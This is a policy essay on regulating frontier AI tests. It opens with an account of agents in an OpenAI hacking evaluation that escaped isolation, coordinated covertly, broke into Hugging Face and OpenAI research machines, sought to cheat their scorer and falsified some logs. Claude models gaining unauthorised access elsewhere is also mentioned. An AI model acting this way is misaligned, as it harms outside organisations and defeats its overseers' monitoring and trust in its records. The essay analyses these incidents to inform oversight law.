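On July 16 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and data on its site. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but not whose agents they were, and it reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

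OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public models because it wanted to learn what the models could do, and so which safeguards they would need on release. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

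The agents got around their isolation, found one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Some also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI restarted the tests by July 8 and didn't discover what the agents were doing until a security alert on July 19.

In late May, while OpenAI was still training the models, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed.

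### METR's investigation

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in it, and a few that found the message board declined to join because they judged the activity unethical.

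Many of the participating agents had exercises that nobody could solve as set. They began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. They could already produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's figures support this account. The 198 exercises its models had never solved were 22 per cent of the 898 in total, but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the board.

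OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. The difference matters less to a legislator than to engineers who want to prevent a repeat. In both accounts, the agents were cheating at a test, and nobody at OpenAI told them to attack anyone.

The investigation left out the warning signs during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own computers and the company's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the published report, although Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any important removal. They had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the findings about motive.

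### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the experimental model and paused some of its training. On August 26, more than five weeks after the discovery, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many training runs and most of the coding that agents did for staff, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made both estimates afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so they may be optimistic.

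OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in this kind of training. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

### The lawsuit and the research exclusion

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). That claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had deployed anything. The strongest evidence for it is that OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour in May and that the monitors weren't running. OpenAI can respond that it had tested the isolation and that the agents escaped by finding flaws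 nobody knew about. But a court could decide that an escape was foreseeable even if the exact route was not.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". He is very likely right, so laws that apply only when someone intends to break into computers would be of little use here.

In Europe, the argument is about whether the AI Act applies at all. Reuters (December 2026) cited a December 4 Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this work because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*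 (The Next Web, October 2026).

The Act's text supports several replies. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had started releasing GPT-5.6 before the attack. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if all of a developer's testing fell outside the Act.

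OpenAI could argue that Article 55 applies only to models on the market, and that the experimental model, which did most of the damage, never went on sale. The Commission might respond that once the agents reached Hugging Face, the test moved into real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to reach Hugging Face, which weakens that response. The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over GPT-5.6 Sol and a much harder one over the experimental model. A legislature that wants its law to cover dangerous tests should say so explicitly in the text.

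### How genetics research grades its experiments

American biologists have worked under graded rules for dangerous experiments since 1976. In 1974, a group of scientists asked colleagues to hold off on some kinds of gene-splicing until somebody assessed the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then issued what are now the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which cover work that combines or synthesises genetic material. Most such work never becomes a product, so a rule about sales would not affect it.

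The Guidelines require more permission as an experiment becomes more hazardous. Leaving aside trials on human volunteers, the 2024 version has these tiers:

| Tier | Who has to agree | Typical work | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Nobody | Genetic material that is not in a cell, organism or virus | None set by the Guidelines |
| Notice | Nobody, but the scientist notifies a local committee when the work starts | Low-risk work that no other tier covers | Usually Biosafety Level 1, an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions |
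| Local approval | The committee, before the work starts | Altering organisms that cause disease in people | Usually Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the organism |
| National approval | The committee and NIH, before the work starts | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it | NIH sets it for each experiment |

The local committee belongs to the university or company doing the research. It must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Local committees handle most decisions, so NIH reviews only a few kinds of experiment.

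Containment and permission usually become stricter together, but they serve different purposes. A Level 4 laboratory, used for the deadliest viruses, has sealed rooms and either its own air supply or sealed cabinets. These protect the neighbourhood even if the committee that approved an experiment misjudged it. The committee decides which precautions the work needs and whether the laboratory has them.

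NIH enforces the Guidelines mainly through its funding. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research has to follow them in all such work, even work that somebody else pays for. A private company with no federal money can choose whether to comply. Frontier developers raise their money privately, so an AI version of the Guidelines would need a statute to bind them.

NIH repeatedly relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA experiments from 1978, as experience suggested that many were safer than scientists had feared. An AI regulator would need the power to move tests into stricter tiers as well as looser ones, because models keep getting more capable.

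### Grading tests of AI models

An AI version could grade each test by the model's dangerous capabilities, the tools it can use, the networks it can reach and the safeguards the developer has removed. These factors matter most in combination. A model with no safeguards can do little harm from a machine with no tools or connections, except through its answers to the tester. If the same model can run programs and reach other computers, its developer is relying entirely on containment to prevent harm.

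| Test | Dangerous capability | Tools and network | Safeguards removed? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff measure a weak model's grammar | Low | None | No | Exempt |
| Red-teamers question a frontier model that complies with any request | High | None | Yes | Notice |
| A frontier model repairs copies of old software | High | Tools on an isolated machine | No | Notice |
| Thousands of agents attempt hacking exercises | High | Tools, and services shared with other company computers | Partly | Company committee first |
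| Agents attack a hospital's live network at the hospital's request | High | Tools and a live network | Partly | Regulator first |

The fourth row resembles OpenAI's test. OpenAI had cut off direct internet access, so the test may have looked isolated on paper, but the agents could reach an internal service that other computers also used. A grading rule should count any shared service as a network connection unless the developer can show that agents can't use it to reach anything else.

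Capability is the hardest factor to grade, because a developer learns what a model can do by testing it. Biologists have a similar difficulty with an altered organism, so they start from the known risk of the parent organism and consider how the alteration might change that risk. An AI developer could put a new model in the same grade as its most capable predecessor, or a higher one if the new model is much larger. The developer could begin with isolated tests, then ask for a lower grade if the results justified one.

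The comparison with biology has limits. Unlike a virus, OpenAI's agents did something close to reading about their containment and looking for a way around it. A level of containment that holds one model may therefore fail against its successor, so specific technical standards for AI tests would go out of date faster than those for biology laboratories.

### Containment as a condition

A law can require containment without requiring permission. The developer could start a test at any time without waiting for approval, but the exemption would apply only if certain protections were in place. The Hugging Face case suggests what these should be. Monitors should run in every test that gives a capable model tools, and someone on duty should have the authority to stop the test. If agents get out, the developer should not restart the test until somebody outside the test team has worked out how they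 did it and what they did next.

The developer should also keep its logs where the agents can't change them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them. The changes they saw were small, but an investigator can't rely on logs that the agents can edit.

The California government's November 2026 recommendations call for verified risk-containment protocols and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet law.

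A legislature would still have to decide what happens when a developer takes every required precaution and the model escapes anyway. If any escape ended the exemption, the developer would have broken the law by running a test that seemed lawful when it began. Developers would have a strong reason to build better containment, but also a reason to keep quiet about a small escape that nobody else had noticed. It would probably be better to base the exemption on the precautions and make the developer pay for any harm, even if it took them all. A developer that skipped the precautions would lose the exemption even if nothing escaped.

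### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on December 2. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment and would require models to meet safety standards set by the government.

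The early testing would answer a criticism of the earlier Hawley and Blumenthal bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, objected that the bill required no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* warns that the government might not learn about a dangerous capability until the company released it.

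A requirement to evaluate models before internal deployment might still not have covered OpenAI's test. If internal deployment begins when staff start using a model for their work, the hacking exercises came before it and were the kind of evaluation that the bill would require. Having government staff run this dangerous test instead would not make it safer, so they would need containment rules too. Another provision, which would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", could fill some of the gap if officials applied it to tests.

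The draft's liability rule, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, fits the case better. Hugging Face could then seek compensation without arguing about whether OpenAI was testing or deploying. Liability leaves a company free to run the test but gives it a financial reason to contain the model properly. It works less well if the damage is more than the company can pay, or if the victim never finds out whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were for five days, and found out because OpenAI told it.

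The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous activity. A bipartisan group in the House had already introduced a similar "kill switch" bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

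An emergency order can help only after somebody has noticed the emergency. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, about a week after most of it was over, so an order would have come too late. Officials could have acted sooner if they had heard about the signs in May. Before the draft text appeared, Bureau of AI objected that the sponsors' phrase "serious and immediate danger" leaves the official to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. Agents escaping from a test would be a clearer trigger. An escape would not always justify an order, but the law could require the developer to stop and explain.

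The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, two years after the attack.

### The price of each tier

Every tier above "exempt" brings back some of the prior permission that the exemption was meant to avoid. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 tests in a year. Of these, 900 are exempt, 80 need only notice, 18 need a company committee's approval, which takes a week each, and two need the regulator's review, which takes 30 days each. Done one after another, the reviews would take 186 days, far less than the 30,000 days needed for a national review of every test. Many of the reviews could also overlap.

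The total waiting time depends heavily on which tests officials send to national review. Moving ten of the 80 notified tests there would add 300 days of waiting, and after an incident like the one in July, a cautious official would be tempted to move many more. Approval should therefore cover a test plan and later versions of the model, as the class permit described earlier does, so that engineers can check a repair without applying again.

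Officials may also lack the methods to grade a model's capability. Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on methods that don't yet exist for evaluating severe risks. Officials could more easily check whether the monitors are on, what the machine connects to and which safeguards the developer has removed.

The most serious objection is that the strictest tiers would cover the most useful safety tests. OpenAI reduced its safeguards to see what its models could do without them. If that requires approval and a gentler test doesn't, a company in a hurry may run the gentler test and learn less about the danger. Officials can limit this by keeping severe tests in the notice tier when they are run in the safest way, on a properly isolated machine.

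Developers would also argue, probably correctly, that a committee couldn't have foreseen flaws that nobody knew about. But a committee could have asked whether the monitors were running, and they were not. Waiting a week for that question would have set OpenAI back much less than losing weeks of training did.

The same reasoning doesn't justify requiring national approval for every hacking test. A company committee with outside members, perhaps including one of the government evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place at the company, could review most of them in days. National approval is worth the longer delay when a test deliberately reaches systems that people outside the company depend on, because no containment protects those people from the model.

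## Records, inspection and penalties

Most tests would fall into the tiers that need no approval, so the developer alone decides whether its activity is a test. Officials can check that decision only during or after the test, and only if they know about it.

### Finding out that a test exists

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Officials usually have to establish that the law covers a company's model before they can order the company to hand over documents, but the facts that would establish this, such as how much computation the company used and what the model can do, are in those documents. Officials can learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, but none of these people can tell them about a model that stays inside the company. S.2938 would let officials demand code and weights from any covered developer, but a company they didn't know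 about could run a powerful system for years.

The circle is probably less of a problem for frontier models than for AI in general, because few companies can afford to build them. Officials can easily list the five or so American developers that Khan counts, but they are less likely to know which unreleased models each developer has and who is using them. A preview with a million users would be in the news on its first day, and officials would only have to work out what it was for. They could much more easily miss forty companies using a model under confidentiality agreements.

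New York will register large frontier developers through a disclosure statement that the RAISE Act requires them to file from January 1, 2027. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. According to Kwon and Casper, California has no equivalent.

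The required details don't include any models or tests. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's financial regulator has broad authority to make rules under the act. The regulator could therefore try to require a list of models, although a developer might reply that the statute's own list covers only the company's identity. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

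Requiring developers to give notice of each test would fill most of this gap. Before starting, a developer would tell the regulator which model it was testing, how many outsiders would have access, what it wanted to learn and when the test would end. It could then begin without waiting for approval, as holders of the FCC's program licence do. If five developers each filed 80 notices a year, officials would receive about eight a week, which is few enough for them to read.

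A notice can be false, and it contains only what the developer chose to write. But because the developer has to file it beforehand, the developer can't use it to invent a research aim after somebody complains. Officials could also punish a failure to file without proving what the test was for. A developer that gave 10,000 outsiders access without filing would have broken the law even if its research was genuine.

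### Summaries and incident reports

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers send officials confidential summaries, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Kwon and Casper object that officials don't receive the evaluation data or methods behind these summaries and can't check them independently. A developer could change a model every day for a month and decide that each change was too small to disclose. Because the summaries cover internal use, the developer also doesn't have to mention a preview given to people outside the company.

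Even an accurate summary can leave out important doubts. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version and other internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

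Incident reports arrive faster. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports can alert officials to a supposed test that has gone wrong. But if a company releases an unapproved model to a million people and no incident occurs, it does not have to file a report.

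A deadline is also of little use until the developer notices the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security evaluations. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

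Anthropic found the January case about seven months late, and could find it only because it had kept the transcripts. An approval law should require developers to keep such logs for several years, along with test plans, lists of users and records of which version each user had. The case also suggests that an outside reviewer can help even before reading anything, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for an outside review.

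### Whistleblowers

Login records show that a customer had access but seldom show why. An employee may know that the sales team was calling the preview a launch. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations inside a company.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports and to update the reporting employee each month on their response. The act's protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An account manager whose boss tells her to call her customers "testers" would probably not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law might protect her. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act. An approval law should protect anyone who could know that a test was really a release, including sales and finance staff.

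Even with protection, employees have to recognise a violation and risk their careers to report it. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, but they also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Relying on tips would be riskier under an approval law, because a single missed violation could be a full release.

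### Auditors

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's statements with its records, which summaries don't allow. But an annual auditor will first see a 30-day preview about six months after it ended, on average. Annual audits are therefore better at discouraging false claims than at stopping a release.

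The July version of the FRONTIER Act would combine annual audits with continuous access. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation that could see unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A legislature could give such an organisation a similar duty to report a test that looked like a release.

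The White House's deadline of December 31, 2026 for hiring outside auditors comes from a voluntary accord that technology companies signed with President Trump in September (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the date at a meeting on December 3. They also promised minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

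Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Their stated job is to monitor model safety, which may not include deciding whether a preview is a test. The deadline for hiring them may still help a future regulator, because each company should have an outsider who knows its systems by the time Congress passes a law.

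### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, with different amounts of access. In May, with access to the company's report and some private material, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had concluded too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

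The terms of access also limited what METR could tell the public. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which shared their most capable internal models with METR. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, and wrote that the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

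Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

METR got much more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but readers still had to take much of the reasoning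 on trust.

So outside reviewers could catch a counting error and correct a misleading emphasis, but they didn't get a precise answer to a hard scientific question in eleven weeks on site. It is usually easier to tell whether a preview was a test. A reviewer can find out how many people had access, whether anybody analysed the results and whether access ended on the promised day. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Outsiders can verify a notice that promises 5,000 testers and an end date of June 30.

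Inspections on this scale also wouldn't need many staff. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, so inspecting five companies this way would take about 140 person-weeks, or three people for most of a year. But an official inspector needs better terms than METR had. The company shouldn't be able to withdraw or veto what the inspector tells the regulator, although it could still ask for trade secrets to stay out of the public version. Anthropic itself accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

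### Who has to prove it was a test

In an ordinary enforcement case, the government has to prove that the developer broke the law. If that includes proving that a preview wasn't a test, the developer benefits from keeping poor records. A legislature can change this by making testing an exception that the developer has to prove. Officials would then only have to show that outsiders had access, which takes little more than login records. The developer would have to justify the test from its own records, as the judges in the whaling case expected Japan to do.

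Under the July FRONTIER Act, if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order suspending work on a model and the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. That is fair because the government is stopping work that may be lawful and should have evidence of the danger. When a developer claims that it was only running a test, the burden should fall on the developer, because it is asking for an exemption and has nearly all the evidence.

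Under this reversed burden of proof, a small developer that ran a genuine test but kept untidy records could lose its case. The law can reduce this risk by listing the required records in advance and keeping the list short. The reversed burden suits civil fines better than criminal prosecutions, in which the government should still have to prove guilt. It also doesn't help with tests that officials never discover.

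### Looking past the label

A developer can keep every required record and still organise its activities to get around the law. Tax authorities have long faced this problem. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer set up a company, used it to transfer shares to herself at a lower rate of tax, and dissolved it within days. She had followed the letter of the rules on corporate reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court held that the transaction was not a reorganisation in substance.

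An anti-evasion clause in an AI law would let officials judge an arrangement by what it does, whatever the company calls it. Suppose the law caps each test at 5,000 outside users and 30 days. A developer runs one test, then gives the model to a "research partner" in which it owns a small stake. The partner opens its own test to the same users the next day, and a second partner does the same a month later. Each test meets the cap, but the users have had three months of continuous service. Under the clause, officials could treat the three tests as a single release without waiting for the legislature to ban that specific arrangement.

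The drawback is that a developer with 4,000 testers and a fixed end date could no longer be sure it was within the law, because an official might decide that the test was in substance a release. Its lawyers might advise it to use only 400, and it would then learn less about the model. Large companies could afford to negotiate with the regulator, but small ones might give up on outside testing.

Combining this clause with the reversed burden would be particularly harsh, because a developer that had met every written limit would still have to prove that it wasn't evading them. Dividing the burden would be fairer. Officials should have to prove evasion if the developer gave accurate notice and stayed within the limits, but a developer that gave no notice or exceeded the limits should have to prove that it was testing.

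### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $10 million a day by releasing a model 30 days before approval and calling the release a test, for a total gain of $300 million. If officials have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the violation and fining the developer, the fine must exceed $600 million for the developer to lose money on average. In general, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection.

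Existing and proposed fines are mostly far smaller. New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The July FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). None of these laws requires approval before release. The table still applies their maximum fines to the example, counting the release as one violation.

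| Penalty | Maximum fine for the 30 days | Expected fine at 50% detection | Enough to cancel a $300 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $30 million | $15 million | No |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $300 million | $150 million | No |
| EU, developer with turnover of $5 billion | $150 million | $75 million | No |
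| EU, developer with turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $300 million | Exactly |
| EU, developer with turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million | Yes |

The figure for emergency orders is probably too pessimistic, because officials who have just ordered a company to stop will be watching it. If detection were certain, the fine would equal the gain. New York's fine would be too small even if detection were certain and a court counted each day as a separate $1 million violation.

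A fine set as a percentage of turnover works well for large companies, but it would be small for a new developer with a valuable model and few sales. A fixed fine of $600 million might be more than such a company could pay, and bankruptcy would limit its losses.

Better detection reduces the fine needed to deter a release. In the example, the break-even fine falls to about $333 million at 90 per cent detection and rises to $3 billion at 10 per cent. Stopping the release quickly also reduces the fine needed. If officials who detect the release stop it after five days, the developer makes only $50 million when caught, and the break-even fine falls from $600 million to $350 million. California did not need a large fine against Uber because it could revoke the cars' registrations.

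Kwon and Casper list other penalties, including personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems do, and a ban on releasing models until the company complies. A ban could be proportionate without anyone estimating profits. If a developer released a model 30 days early, the regulator could add 60 days to its wait for approval. At $10 million a day, this would cost the developer $600 million, or less if the model were less profitable. Users would also lose the model for those two months, and some might already depend on it.

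The example also assumes that the developer cares only about money and knows it is breaking the law. Getting caught would also damage its reputation, so a somewhat smaller fine might be enough to deter it. But an early release can win customers who stay for years, which would make the gain much larger than 30 days' earnings.

A fine large enough to deter deliberate evasion would also frighten developers that honestly misjudged an unclear rule. American tax law deals with a similar problem by charging a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax when a transaction has no economic substance, and 40 per cent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. An AI law could reserve its largest fines for developers that failed to give notice of a test or lied in the notice. A developer that accurately disclosed the number of users, the terms and the dates, but wrongly believed they amounted to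 a test, would have to stop and pay back what it had earned.

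## A draft definition applied to hard cases

A developer can describe a test accurately and still misjudge whether the law permits it, so the law's wording has to be clear before the test starts. The clause below is an example of such wording, not a recommendation. It is written for a law that bars developers from deploying a frontier model until a regulator approves it, and most of the clause's numbers come from the worked examples in earlier sections.

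1. A developer deploys a model when it gives anyone outside the company access to it, except in a test that follows this clause. People who work under the company's direction are part of the company. Affiliates are not.
2. The developer may give access to up to 100 named experts whom it engages to find faults, and to up to 5,000 other people. Everyone who sends requests to the model counts, even through another company's product.
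3. Before the test, the developer must write down what it wants to learn, how it will analyse the results, and why it needs that many people for that long.
4. The developer may not charge testers, directly or through the price of another product. It may not take advance orders or urge people to use the model for their work. It may pay testers and publish test results.
5. Access for the 5,000 may last no more than 30 days in any twelve months, and the developer must announce the last day in advance. The limits on people and time cover the model, everything the developer makes by modifying it, and all affiliates together.
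6. In every test, inside or outside the company, the developer must keep the model on computers it controls, monitor it whenever it has tools, and be able to shut it down at once. The model may not act on people or systems outside the test unless the regulator agrees.
7. Before a test that involves outsiders or gives the model tools, the developer must tell the regulator who will take part, what the plan is and when the test will end. It must send in the results afterwards and keep the plan, the list of testers and the logs for five years.
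8. A developer that breaks paragraphs 2 to 5 has deployed the model from that moment. A developer that breaks paragraph 6 or 7 must suspend the test, and deploys the model if it carries on. The regulator may treat several arrangements as deployment if together they give users a continuing service, but must prove this if the developer gave accurate notice.
9. The regulator may raise or lower the numbers in this clause by regulation.

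### What the paragraphs do

Paragraph 1 starts with access because login records can prove it. It defines testing by a list of conditions because defining it as "whatever comes before deployment" would be circular.

Paragraph 2 counts people rather than accounts because one business account can serve a million people. Experts have a separate allowance, so they don't have to leave when a trial with volunteers ends.

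Paragraph 3 lets officials compare what the developer did with what it planned, so they don't have to guess its motives. Paragraph 4 bars sales and advance orders but lets the developer tell the public what its tests found.

Paragraph 5 applies its limit over any twelve months rather than per calendar year. Otherwise a developer could run one test in December and another in January, and give the same people about 60 days of unbroken access.

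Paragraph 6 applies to in-house tests because they can also harm outsiders. Its shutdown duty resembles the one in the House "kill switch" bill, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Paragraph 7 requires notice but not permission, so the developer can start testing as soon as it has filed the notice. Paragraph 8 distinguishes a launch disguised as a test from a test whose notice was filed late. If the developer has been open about the test, the regulator must prove evasion.

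Legislators have disagreed about powers like the one in paragraph 9. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the legislature removed that power to meet opponents' concerns and replaced it with an annual report recommending changes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. A power that only loosens limits would not suit a testing cap, because a trial with 5,000 people may become too risky as models improve.

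Some of the clause's words are still vague. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. The phrase "act on" in paragraph 6 could cause the same problem.

### Three disputed wordings

As printed, the clause lets staff use an unapproved model as much as they like, treats publishing the weights as deployment, and doesn't cap inference compute. Experts disagree about all three choices.

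The July FRONTIER Act would let large developers decide whether to "internally utilize" a model but require them to explain how they decide. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test the model first. Hashim and colleagues think the other powers it would give CAISI would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research, a much broader restriction than a cap on running one unapproved model.

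The FRONTIER text gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment, even if the public already uses the model online. Supporters of open models would prefer a rule that considers how much danger publishing the weights adds.

| Issue | Possible wording | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | "Use inside the company is not deployment." | Engineers can work without asking a lawyer. | A company can run its whole business on a model nobody has approved. |
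| Internal use | "A developer also deploys a model when it relies on the output for anything except testing that model." | The rule covers payroll, product code and work done for clients. | It also covers much AI research, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. |
| Open weights | "Publishing the weights is deployment." | Nobody can make an irreversible release under the name of a test. | Independent researchers have to wait, or work on machines somebody else controls. |
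| Open weights | "Publishing the weights is deployment unless equally capable weights are already public." | Harmless publications avoid a queue. | The developer makes the first judgement of what is "equally capable", and can't undo a mistake. |
| Compute cap | "Before approval, the developer may use no more than 10^23 operations to run the model." | Officials have one total to check. | Training by trial and error can use up the allowance before the model is finished. |
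| Compute cap | The same, "not counting attempts it uses only to train the model." | Training can continue. | The company has a reason to describe staff work as practice. |

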